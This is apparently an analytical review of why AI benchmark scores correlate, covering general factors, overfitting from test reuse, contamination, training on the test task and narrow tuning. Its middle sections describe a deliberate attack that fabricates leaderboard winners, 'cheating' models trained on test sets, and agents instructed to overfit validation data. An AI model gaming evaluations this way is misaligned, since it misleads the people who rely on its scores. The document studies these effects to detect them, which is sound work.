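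Training choices could be part of the reason. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models from that leaderboard. They preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rises steadily with model size. Models set up to follow a chat format do much better on the factor for an instruction-following test and worse on the factor for MuSR. If some developers train for chat and others don't, scores on the two benchmarks will diverge among models of similar strength.

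The general factor in Hardy and colleagues' analysis ranks models much like the leaderboard does overall (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% is also in the top 1% on the general factor. Even with a strong general factor, then, the two rankings can disagree almost completely about which models are best.

### An index built on one dimension

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts this agreement to work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model m has one capability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

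score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 12%. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

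They say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The capability estimates also predict METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers specialize. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one, for example, would have mathematics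 scores typical of a generally stronger model.

The index can't show whether the general factor is weakening. It gives every model a single capability score, however badly that score fits the model's results, so the index can jump because models improved on everything or because they improved a great deal on a few tests. If the general factor were weakening, the errors in the fit would be larger for newer models, but Ho and colleagues don't report those errors by release date.

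### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer makes the most direct claim that the link between benchmarks has weakened. Krakauer divided models into four periods and calculated the leading component's share of the variance in MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval scores for each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Leading component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
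| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all scaled up the same recipe at first, so their models improved at everything together, but that developers then diverged into reasoning models, tool use and specialized training.

The first and last rows carry almost no information. If we standardize four unrelated benchmarks scored on three models, the leading component's share will average about 72%, because three points can't spread out in many directions. With four models, the average is roughly 60%. The 64% in the last row is therefore about what we would expect from unrelated benchmarks, but with so few models it is also compatible with a strong general factor.

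Fisher's test gives a rough idea of the uncertainty if we treat each average as a single correlation. On Fisher's scale, 0.90 becomes 1.47 and 0.43 becomes 0.46. With eight and four models, the standard error of the difference is √(1/5 + 1/1) = 1.10, so z is about 0.9. A difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. An average of six correlations is somewhat steadier than a single one, but the gain is limited because all six come from the same four models.

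Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period and suggests that a new dimension may be emerging. But the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, so 1.88 would be 47% of the total, which together with the leading component's 64% makes 111%. All the eigenvalues in this table are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. The last period has four models, so the correct value is 1.41. Four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, which average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable.

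Range restriction could explain the fall without any change in the underlying relation. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.90 drops to 0.43 if the spread of scores shrinks to 23% of what it was. The models did bunch together on Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale for the general factor. The 2023–24 period runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to at least 58 for GPT-4, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both from the last period, are tied at 100.

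Scores on MMLU and GSM8K were also close to the maximum by then, and five of the six pairs include at least one of them. When models score almost the same on a benchmark, small differences in prompting can reorder them, and Krakauer took most scores from developers' own reports, which use different setups.

### A better comparison, and what date explains

Krakauer's stronger evidence comes from comparing the two middle periods, with seven models in each and GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark. The leading component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. Parallel analysis confirms a general factor in both periods, so neither figure is just small-sample noise.

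The shares imply average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (Fisher's test gives a z of about 0.8). The unequal lengths of the periods alone could produce a decline of this kind, because MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year and the earlier period lasts 13 months, while April to September 2024 lasts six. Krakauer argues that the decline can't come from a shared time trend, because models within a six-month period are nearly contemporary, but the earlier period is more than twice that long.

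The expanding window shows no comparable fall, because the older models stay in it. Krakauer reports that, with GPQA Diamond included, the leading component's share ends at 90% and the effective dimension rises from 1.3 to 1.9. These figures can't both be right, because a share of 90% limits the effective dimension to 1/0.9², or 1.23, which is the value Krakauer gives elsewhere for all 19 models. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier version of the data, since Krakauer mentions that the paper's GPQA coverage has expanded.

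Adjusting for date lowers the share over all 19 models from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stay positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still finds a general factor. So the benchmarks agree only partly because later models are better at everything.

Krakauer interprets the drop as the removal of "temporal inflation" and considers it no coincidence that 77% is also the share for mid-2024. But date adjustment also lowers genuine correlations, as shown earlier, and a completely genuine general factor would have produced a similar drop. A share of 90% corresponds to an average correlation of 0.875, so suppose that the general factor accounts for 87.5% of each benchmark's variance and unrelated influences account for the rest. Suppose also that date accounts for 60% of the variance, near the middle of the range given earlier, entirely through the general factor. Adjusting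 for date then leaves 27.5 points of general variance and 12.5 points of unrelated variance, which lowers the correlation to 27.5/40 = 0.69 and the leading component's share to 75%.

Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and concluded that models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the leading component, so once we subtract it, each model's leftover scores add up to almost zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. If the leftovers summed to exactly zero and had equal variance across k benchmarks, their average correlation would be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

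The individual correlations are more informative than that average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate positively (0.59), as do GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which fits a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But these correlations are calculated across all 19 models together, so they don't show that the difference grew.

### Stronger models, not later ones

Sha and Zhao have far more data, covering 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all the models, the benchmarks have an effective dimension of 1.66. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and recalculated the effective dimension in a moving window of 500. It started at 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the best. Repeated draws of 300 models from the upper middle and from the top gave 1.60 and 2.68, with standard deviations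 of about 0.1, so the rise is not due to chance in sampling.

The horizontal axis is average score, not time, and all the models come from a leaderboard that ran for about nine months, so the rise does not show that the general factor weakened as the field advanced. "Frontier" here means high-scoring, so a 2024 model can count as frontier when a 2025 model does not.

Selecting models by average score also raises the effective dimension by itself. Suppose six benchmarks all correlate at 0.7, with normally distributed scores. The leading eigenvalue is 4.5, the other five are 0.3 each, and the effective dimension is 1.74. If we keep only the better half of the models by average score, the variance along the leading component falls from 4.5 to 1.64, because cutting a normal distribution at its middle leaves 36% of its variance. The variance in the other five directions stays the same. The correlation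 between benchmarks drops to 0.43 and the effective dimension rises to 3.15, although neither the models nor the underlying relation between the benchmarks has changed.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) made this selection on three families of leaderboards, including the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the better half of each, the effective dimension was between 2.86 and 4.80. The paper interprets this as further dimensions becoming visible at the frontier. These dimensions may well exist, and they matter to anyone choosing among good models, but the example shows that a stable general factor can also produce a value in that range.

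On a broader set of 31 benchmarks and 49 frontier models from Epoch AI, the same paper found the reverse, with effective dimension falling from 7.12 for all the models to 5.71 for the better half. But halving the number of models lowers effective dimension by itself. By Sha and Zhao's formula, T unrelated benchmarks and N models have an effective dimension of about TN/(T + N), which is 19 for the 49 models and about 14 for half of them. Relative to this baseline, the better half is slightly higher, at about 42% against 37% for all the models.

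Sha and Zhao tried to rule out ceiling effects by standardizing every benchmark within each window, and the decline in effective dimension from the weakest models to the upper middle became even clearer. Standardizing stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but it can't undo range restriction, because correlations don't depend on units. Selection would raise the effective dimension, so the low value in the upper middle needs another explanation. One possibility is the leaderboard's many near-copies, since a window made up of a few tight clusters varies in few directions.

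The only real time series in *BenchScope* covers 134 agents submitted to a single benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and treats each of the benchmark's 500 problems as a separate test. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, the effective dimension fell by 28%, which would mean the agents had become more alike. When Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 problems whose variance had changed by less than 20%, the decline disappeared. The apparent decline came from problems that nearly every agent could now solve.

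For those agents, the leading component is almost identical to the overall success rate. The next component explains 7.3% of the variance and separates agents from before and after the start of 2025 with high accuracy. Newer agents solve a somewhat different mix of problems from older agents of equal strength, which suggests a small second dimension that changes with time.

### One factor by one test, several by another

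Zhu has the best data on recent models, with 96 configurations that one evaluator scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks that an agent carries out with tools. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure anything that the other eight don't.

The structural test, parallel analysis, indicates that the 12 benchmarks share one factor and that the economic benchmarks do not form a separate group. The first eigenvalue is 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The result is the same after adjusting for date.

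The predictive test worked as follows:

1. Set one economic benchmark aside and divide the configurations into five parts.
2. On four of the parts, estimate factors from the other 11 benchmarks.
3. On those same parts, learn to predict the missing benchmark, once from the plain average of the other scores and once from three factors.
4. Predict the missing scores in the fifth part and compare the errors.
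5. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, then do the same for the other economic benchmarks.

The plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and the three factors for 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. Predictions from two, four and five factors also beat the average. The advantage was just as large for the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic tasks.

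These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small. But with random forests or boosted trees, which can learn more complicated relations, the three factors instead did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression with either set of inputs and 96 rows is little data for them. The reversal still makes the finding less secure than the interval suggests.

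The two results are compatible because parallel analysis makes it very hard for any component after a strong leading one to pass. The 12 eigenvalues add up to 12. The first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other 11, and the second would need 1.57 of that, or 64%, to pass. It is actually 0.91, which is 37% of the remainder and almost six times the average of the ten eigenvalues below it. It falls short because the threshold comes from shuffled tables, which have no strong leading component and so have much more variance left for their later eigenvalues.

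Much weaker structure is enough to improve prediction. Suppose scores on the agent benchmarks correlate slightly more with one another than with scores on science questions. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, while a model with several factors can give more weight to the other agent benchmarks when it predicts an agent score. Each prediction improves only a little, but the improvement is consistent enough across 96 rows to detect. Zhu similarly attributes the disagreement to differences in what the tests require and how many models they need. The scores therefore have one dominant dimension and some weaker structure that helps with prediction.

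*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reaches a similar result using a different table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two components predicted missing scores better than one, and adding more did not help. One component orders the models by overall capability and has the same sign on every benchmark. The other divides the benchmarks by subject.

Because the threshold is so high, six of the seven parallel analyses in Krakauer's appendix are not evidence against a second factor, just as the 64% is not evidence for one. None of the seven finds a second factor, but only the analysis with six benchmarks could have. With all 19 models and five benchmarks, for example, the first eigenvalue is 4.50, which leaves 0.50 for the other four combined, while the second would need to exceed 1.48.

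### Has the general factor weakened?

These results suggest, but do not show, that the relationship between benchmarks has weakened. The main evidence is the fall from 92% to 77% between Krakauer's two middle periods, but each period has only seven models, the earlier one covers a longer time, and the difference is well within chance. The lower figure of 64% adds no support. Sha and Zhao's rise at the top of the leaderboard and the high values in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* come from comparing strong models with weak ones, and selecting models by average score can produce such values even if the general factor is constant.

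There is no good evidence that the general factor has stayed constant either. Zhu's July 2026 figure of 79% for the leading component can't be read as a decline from Krakauer's 90%, because it comes from a different set of 12 mostly harder benchmarks. Zhu's data do show that a dominant factor still existed among frontier models in mid-2026, well after reasoning models and agents arrived.

Detecting a fall in the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.90 to 0.73 with 80% power takes about 56 independent models in each period. No study here has two periods of that size with the same benchmarks and a similar spread of scores. Zhu's table is large enough for one period, and evaluators could build the other by continuing to run the same versions of its 12 benchmarks on new models.

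## Finding the cause of a weakened relation

If gains on A predict gains on B less well than before, and neither a saturated test nor a narrower range of models is responsible, what to do next depends on the cause. New questions for A will repair the comparison if leaked questions have inflated its scores, but they won't help if developers have trained their models for A at B's expense.

Published scores alone rarely show why a relation weakened, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that architectures have changed over the years, but so has the training data, which developers increasingly tune to benchmark tasks. A regression on release date can't separate the effects of these two changes. The more convincing tests change either the questions, their format, the models'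 preparation, or the date the questions come from, and hold everything else constant.

### Repeated use of one test set

Researchers who keep the model that scores best on A select partly for luck on A's particular questions. Adaptive overfitting, as this is called, requires no leak because the published scores are enough. Suppose a team tries 1,000 equally good models that each answer 80% of such questions correctly, with independent errors. On average, the best model's score will be 3.2 standard errors too high, which is 5.8 points on a test of 500 questions but 1.3 points on a test of 10,000. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

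If we plot scores on a fresh sample of the same kind of question against scores on the old test, overfitted models keep moving right without moving up.

Kaggle competitions provide the data for this plot. Each test set has a public part, whose score participants see after every submission, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two parts in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, private scores rose almost point for point with public ones, except in one where the split wasn't random. The average gap exceeded two points in only five of the 34, and all five had either a very small test set (one had 90 public items) or a faulty split.

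There was mild overfitting. The top tenth of submissions had more large gaps than chance would produce, but the effects were typically below one point, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the lower scores on the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets largely to differences between the old and new images, so those scores don't contradict the finding of mild overfitting.

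It is less clear that this good record extends to language models. One explanation for it, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly react to clear new records, so most submissions don't change what people try next and little information about the test questions leaks out. But a language model suite reports many scores, and a model can set a record on any of them or on any weighted average. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, that is the difference between 14 and 1,000.

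They also attacked copies of four real leaderboards. The attack submits thousands of random "routers", each of which sends each prompt to one of two models, and then combines the routers by majority vote according to the feedback. The result was a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average when the attacker saw only new records on the overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks. On one leaderboard, HELM Lite, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%.

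This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers some evidence from AI agents that did machine learning research on eight datasets. One agent tried many models against a validation set. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it largely matched the first agent's results. So little information fits into 32 tokens that the strategy can't have depended much on quirks of the validation set.

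The test can also detect overfitting. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary. The method caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

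But most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and many language benchmarks are far smaller. In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. If N is the number of possible sequences of such answers, n the number of test examples and δ the accepted chance of failure, the score is off by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

With 50 submissions and seven records, N is about 14 million, and the bound is 4.7 points for 5,000 examples. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is about 24 points, which is too loose to be useful. These are worst cases, and actual inflation is probably much lower. Reuse is still a possible cause when A is small or when developers can watch its separate tasks, but it is an unlikely one when A is large and has one headline score.

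### Contamination

Contamination can raise scores much further than luck can. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small "cheating" models on the public test sets. One version of BART, an old and small language model, beat the best legitimate model on nine of ten HELM Lite tests. It scored 99.9% on legal questions, compared with the leader's 75.7%.

A contaminated model has a higher A score than its B score would suggest, so its dot lies below the line. If only some models were trained on A's questions, the scatter grows. If newer models are more likely to have been trained on them, the slope can fall too. Uneven training for A has the same effects, so you can't distinguish it from contamination using the plot.

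The usual test for contamination is to write new questions that match those in A and compare scores. For GSM1k (2024), people wrote grade-school word problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families lost several points on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. The difference between models matters because slightly harder questions lower every model's score, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet, while contamination should cause a larger drop in the models exposed to the original questions.

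It takes less work to test with questions that already have dates. A model can't have memorized a question that appeared after its training data ends, so a drop in accuracy at that cutoff suggests that older questions leaked into the training data. Researchers have seen such drops on LiveCodeBench, which collects dated programming problems. But *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on how the questions are built.

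They started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025, and had a language model turn theorems from them into 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. Eight models answered these questions, and their accuracy did not show the expected decay, but was on average 2.2 points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). The researchers then blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. On one set of papers, three models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse after their cutoffs. On LiveCodeBench, having a language model rewrite the problems removed the decay, although the underlying solutions stayed the same.

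The likely explanation is that models recall wording, so rewriting a question makes the memory useless. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't prove that the source material stayed out of the training data. It is better evidence that any memory of the material doesn't help on those questions, which may be all that someone comparing A with B needs to know.

The evidence for decay is weaker on the newer set of abstracts, where three models lost 0.7, 2.3 and 1.5 points. With 400 papers and five blanks per paper, the standard error of such a difference is at least 2.2 points, so each of these losses could be due to chance.

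The later generated questions were probably a little easier, since scores on them rose by 2.2 points and newer papers can't have leaked more than older ones. Similar changes in difficulty could create a drop in scores or hide one. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs largely removes this problem. The cutoff is October 2023 for o3-mini and June 2024 for o4-mini. If contamination matters, o4-mini's lead should be largest on questions from the months in between, which only its training data could have included.

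### Training on the test task

A model can also be well prepared for a test without having seen any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test during training. They don't regard it as cheating, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

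Developers match pretraining data to benchmarks in several ways. Some, like the Qwen team, add question-and-answer data. The Llama 3 and Gemma teams chose their data mixtures by checking which ones led to the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a more direct method, which scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a small classifier to recognize the top 10%, and by default keeps only the tenth of the text that the classifier scores highest.

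Uneven preparation acts like noise in A. In the earlier example, A has a spread of 10 points, the slope is 1 and the correlation is 0.90. If a random half of the models gain 10 points on A from special preparation, the slope falls to 0.8 and the correlation to 0.81, even though the models' general ability hasn't changed. Adding questions to A won't help, because this kind of noise doesn't average out.

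To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models (models without later chat training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. Their regression was

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c the point at which models start to beat guessing, r the guessing level, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

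Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, close to the lead that the newer models had held.

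Contamination could explain part of the original gap, so the researchers changed the format but kept the questions. In one format, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the other, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one, as on MMLU. The table gives the gap, in points, between newer and older models.

| Benchmark | Most probable continuation | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
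| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had memorized the questions, they should have done better in both formats. They were better at the multiple-choice format itself, but apparently knew no more than older models that had used the same amount of computation.

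This argument is strong for MMLU and weaker for GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. Training on worked solutions to 600,000 problems teaches a model a good deal of mathematics as well as a format. The experiment shows that such practice could account for the newer models' lead on GSM8K. Whether that lead counts as real depends on whether the user wants word problems solved.

### What equal preparation measures

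If benchmarks rank models differently because the models are unevenly prepared for them, equal preparation should make the rankings agree again. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set for five epochs, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

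| | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Kendall correlation between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite order | 24% | 12% |
| Kendall correlation between the two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Leading component's share of the variance | 70% | 86% |

The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The most striking case is NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average correlation with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Someone looking only at the released models might have concluded that the benchmark measured something quite separate.

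Fine-tuning itself might make the models alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt address this by ranking the base models on how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning (0.78), so the agreement must reflect something the models already had.

But some of the improvement probably has a simpler cause. Before fine-tuning, the smallest models score close to guessing on many tests, and their ranking at that level is mostly noise. Fine-tuning raises their scores above guessing, which would raise the correlations even if all the models had been equally unprepared. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

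After equal preparation, a score measures a model's *potential*, or how well it could do once someone adapts it. A team choosing a base model to fine-tune needs this score. A company that will use a model without adapting it needs the ordinary score, and so does a forecaster working from published results. If the relation between A and B returns after equal preparation, we know why it weakened, but published scores on A still predict published scores on B less well than they used to.

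The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the models' weights or a fine-tuning service, which some commercial developers don't readily offer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. With this method too, the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematics tests in the table, agreed much more closely.

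### Narrow optimization

Some training improves A and leaves B unchanged or makes it worse. New questions for A won't reveal this, because the model has actually improved at A. The clearest test is to compare a tuned model with the model it started from, on A and on several versions of B. If the tuned model scores higher on A but no higher on B, the extra training didn't transfer.

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven public models that other teams had tuned to fix SWE-bench-style software bugs. They wrote three new tests based on Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and added recent problems from LiveCodeBench. If the tuning had taught general skills, those skills would likely show on the new Django tests.

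| Test | Tuned models that improved | Median change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 of 7 | +27.4 |
| Writing a Django method from its description | 6 of 7 | +2.5 |
| Completing a half-written Django method | 1 of 7 | −5.0 |
| Repairing a broken Django method | 1 of 7 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −0.9 |

Across the four tests other than SWE-bench, scores declined in 18 of 28 comparisons and improved in 10. Shibaev and colleagues interpret this as no transfer with occasional damage. That is fair, but the total overstates the damage, because two of the seven models sometimes failed to follow the instructions, and they account for seven of the 18 declines. Without those two models, there are 11 declines and nine improvements.

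The changes also varied by task. Nearly all the models got slightly better at writing methods and worse at completing and repairing them. The gains in writing are small relative to the noise, since a score near 65% on 359 test items has a standard error of 2.5 points. Four of the seven models also share a base model, so their results are not fully independent. The decline in repair is more surprising because the models were tuned to fix bugs. The test setup may partly explain it. On SWE-bench, these models search files and run programs over many steps, but on the Django tests they had no such tools and only one attempt.

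The researchers also tuned two base models on each Django task separately. Each of the six resulting models improved on the task it was tuned on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores rose in five comparisons and fell in 13. The same tuning method can therefore appear to produce a large improvement or a decline, depending on which test the developer reports.

The models in the study were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, tuned on narrow data. Leading developers train on many tasks at once, and their models have improved on many coding tests together, so the study is weak evidence about the largest commercial models. But it shows what tuning for one benchmark can do, which is a good reason to distrust a claim of better coding that rests on SWE-bench alone.

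Mathematics raises the same question, since developers have put much effort into mathematical reasoning in the hope that it will help elsewhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, generalized well, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

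So the training method may matter as much as the subject. In the coding study, DeepSWE-Preview, whose makers relied on reinforcement learning, was the only one of the seven models with more improvements than declines. But it also started from a different base model, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

After tuning, a model may score lower on B because it has lost an ability, or only because it has picked up habits that suit A, such as always answering in a certain format. Giving the tuned model and its base the same short practice on B would help to tell these causes apart. If the tuned model then catches up with its base, the ability was still there.

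### When B's target has moved

These causes all involve a change in A or in the models, but the relation can also weaken because B no longer tests the same thing. Some benchmarks regularly get new questions, and even a fixed benchmark is usually meant to represent work that changes over time.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, including patents, medical abstracts, legal citations and reports of security flaws. They grouped each model's scores by the year of the item and used the score from one year to predict the score from a later year. Since the models stayed the same, any change had to come from the items.

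Prediction errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most. Using only the latest year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years, as a single benchmark score does. On LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting the next month more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to 12.

Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer items in a test of scientific citations but better on newer items in a test based on news articles. So there is no general correction for age to apply to old scores.

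A moved target often shifts all models' scores together. On a plot of A against B, the line for the newer period is then higher or lower, but its slope and the scatter around it stay about the same. Thomas and colleagues found that much of their gain in forecasting monthly scores came from correcting errors that the models shared, which don't affect rankings. But rankings do sometimes change, and methods that accounted for dates roughly halved the share of yearly choices in which the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best.

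Contamination can look like a change in the questions, because both make models do worse on recent ones. The timing helps to tell them apart, since a leak produces a drop at each model's own training cutoff, while a change in the questions affects all models at the same date. On LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues report that the advantage of recent scores remains after they allow for training cutoffs, so leaks don't seem to fully explain it.

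If B is a benchmark with changing questions, the simple fix is to score old and new models on the same edition. If B represents real work, someone has to collect recent examples of that work.

### An order for the tests

The steps below start with desk work and end with new training runs. A relation can weaken for several reasons at once, so the remaining steps are still needed after one step finds a cause.

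1. **Look at which models lie below the line, and read their documentation.** If most of them were tuned for A or come from one developer, narrow optimization or uneven preparation is the first suspect. Then use A's size to estimate how much luck repeated use could have added. If B falls short by ten points and luck could explain one, reuse isn't the main cause.
2. **Sort existing results by the date of the question.** This needs results for single questions but no new runs. Drops at each model's own cutoff suggest contamination, and a change at one date for all models suggests that the target has moved.
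3. **Run A again in a different format.** If the newer models' advantage disappears, they were better prepared for the format.
4. **Run tuned models and their base models on A and on several versions of B.** This shows whether the extra training transferred. It costs only evaluation time, but it requires access to the base models.
5. **Write new questions for A.** With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions and accuracy near 80%, the difference for one model has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a study needs a true drop of about 5 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An equal drop for all models suggests harder questions. A larger drop for some suggests contamination or, if it is small and affects the models that developers selected by their A scores, repeated use.
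6. **Give every model the same practice on A and B, then test again.** For 30 models, two benchmarks and three learning rates, that is 180 fine-tuning runs. If the relation returns, uneven preparation was hiding it.
7. **Train two copies of a model that differ only in the suspected training data.** This is the most direct evidence about cause. For the largest models only their developers could afford it, and König and colleagues warn that results from smaller stand-ins may not carry over.

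## Judging whether benchmark gains amount to general progress

Most comparisons of progress across benchmarks are meant to help people judge whether new models will be better at work that no benchmark covers. Explaining why progress on one benchmark in a pair no longer predicts progress on the other doesn't answer this question. New models usually beat old ones on many benchmarks at once, and whether they will also be better at other work depends on why the scores rise together.

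### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

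A table of scores can look the same in both worlds. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a part common to all benchmarks and a part specific to that one. If the common part has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and the specific part 5 points, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

r = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

In the deep world, the common part is the model's ability and the specific part is whatever is peculiar to the test. In the contingent world, the common part is how much the developer spends across all fields, and the specific part is the extra emphasis it puts on one field. The formula is the same in both, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them.

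The predictions differ if developers shift their investment so that each specializes in a different field. In the contingent world, if this doubles the standard deviation of the specific part to 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.5. In the deep world, there is nothing to specialize in, so the correlation stays at 0.8.

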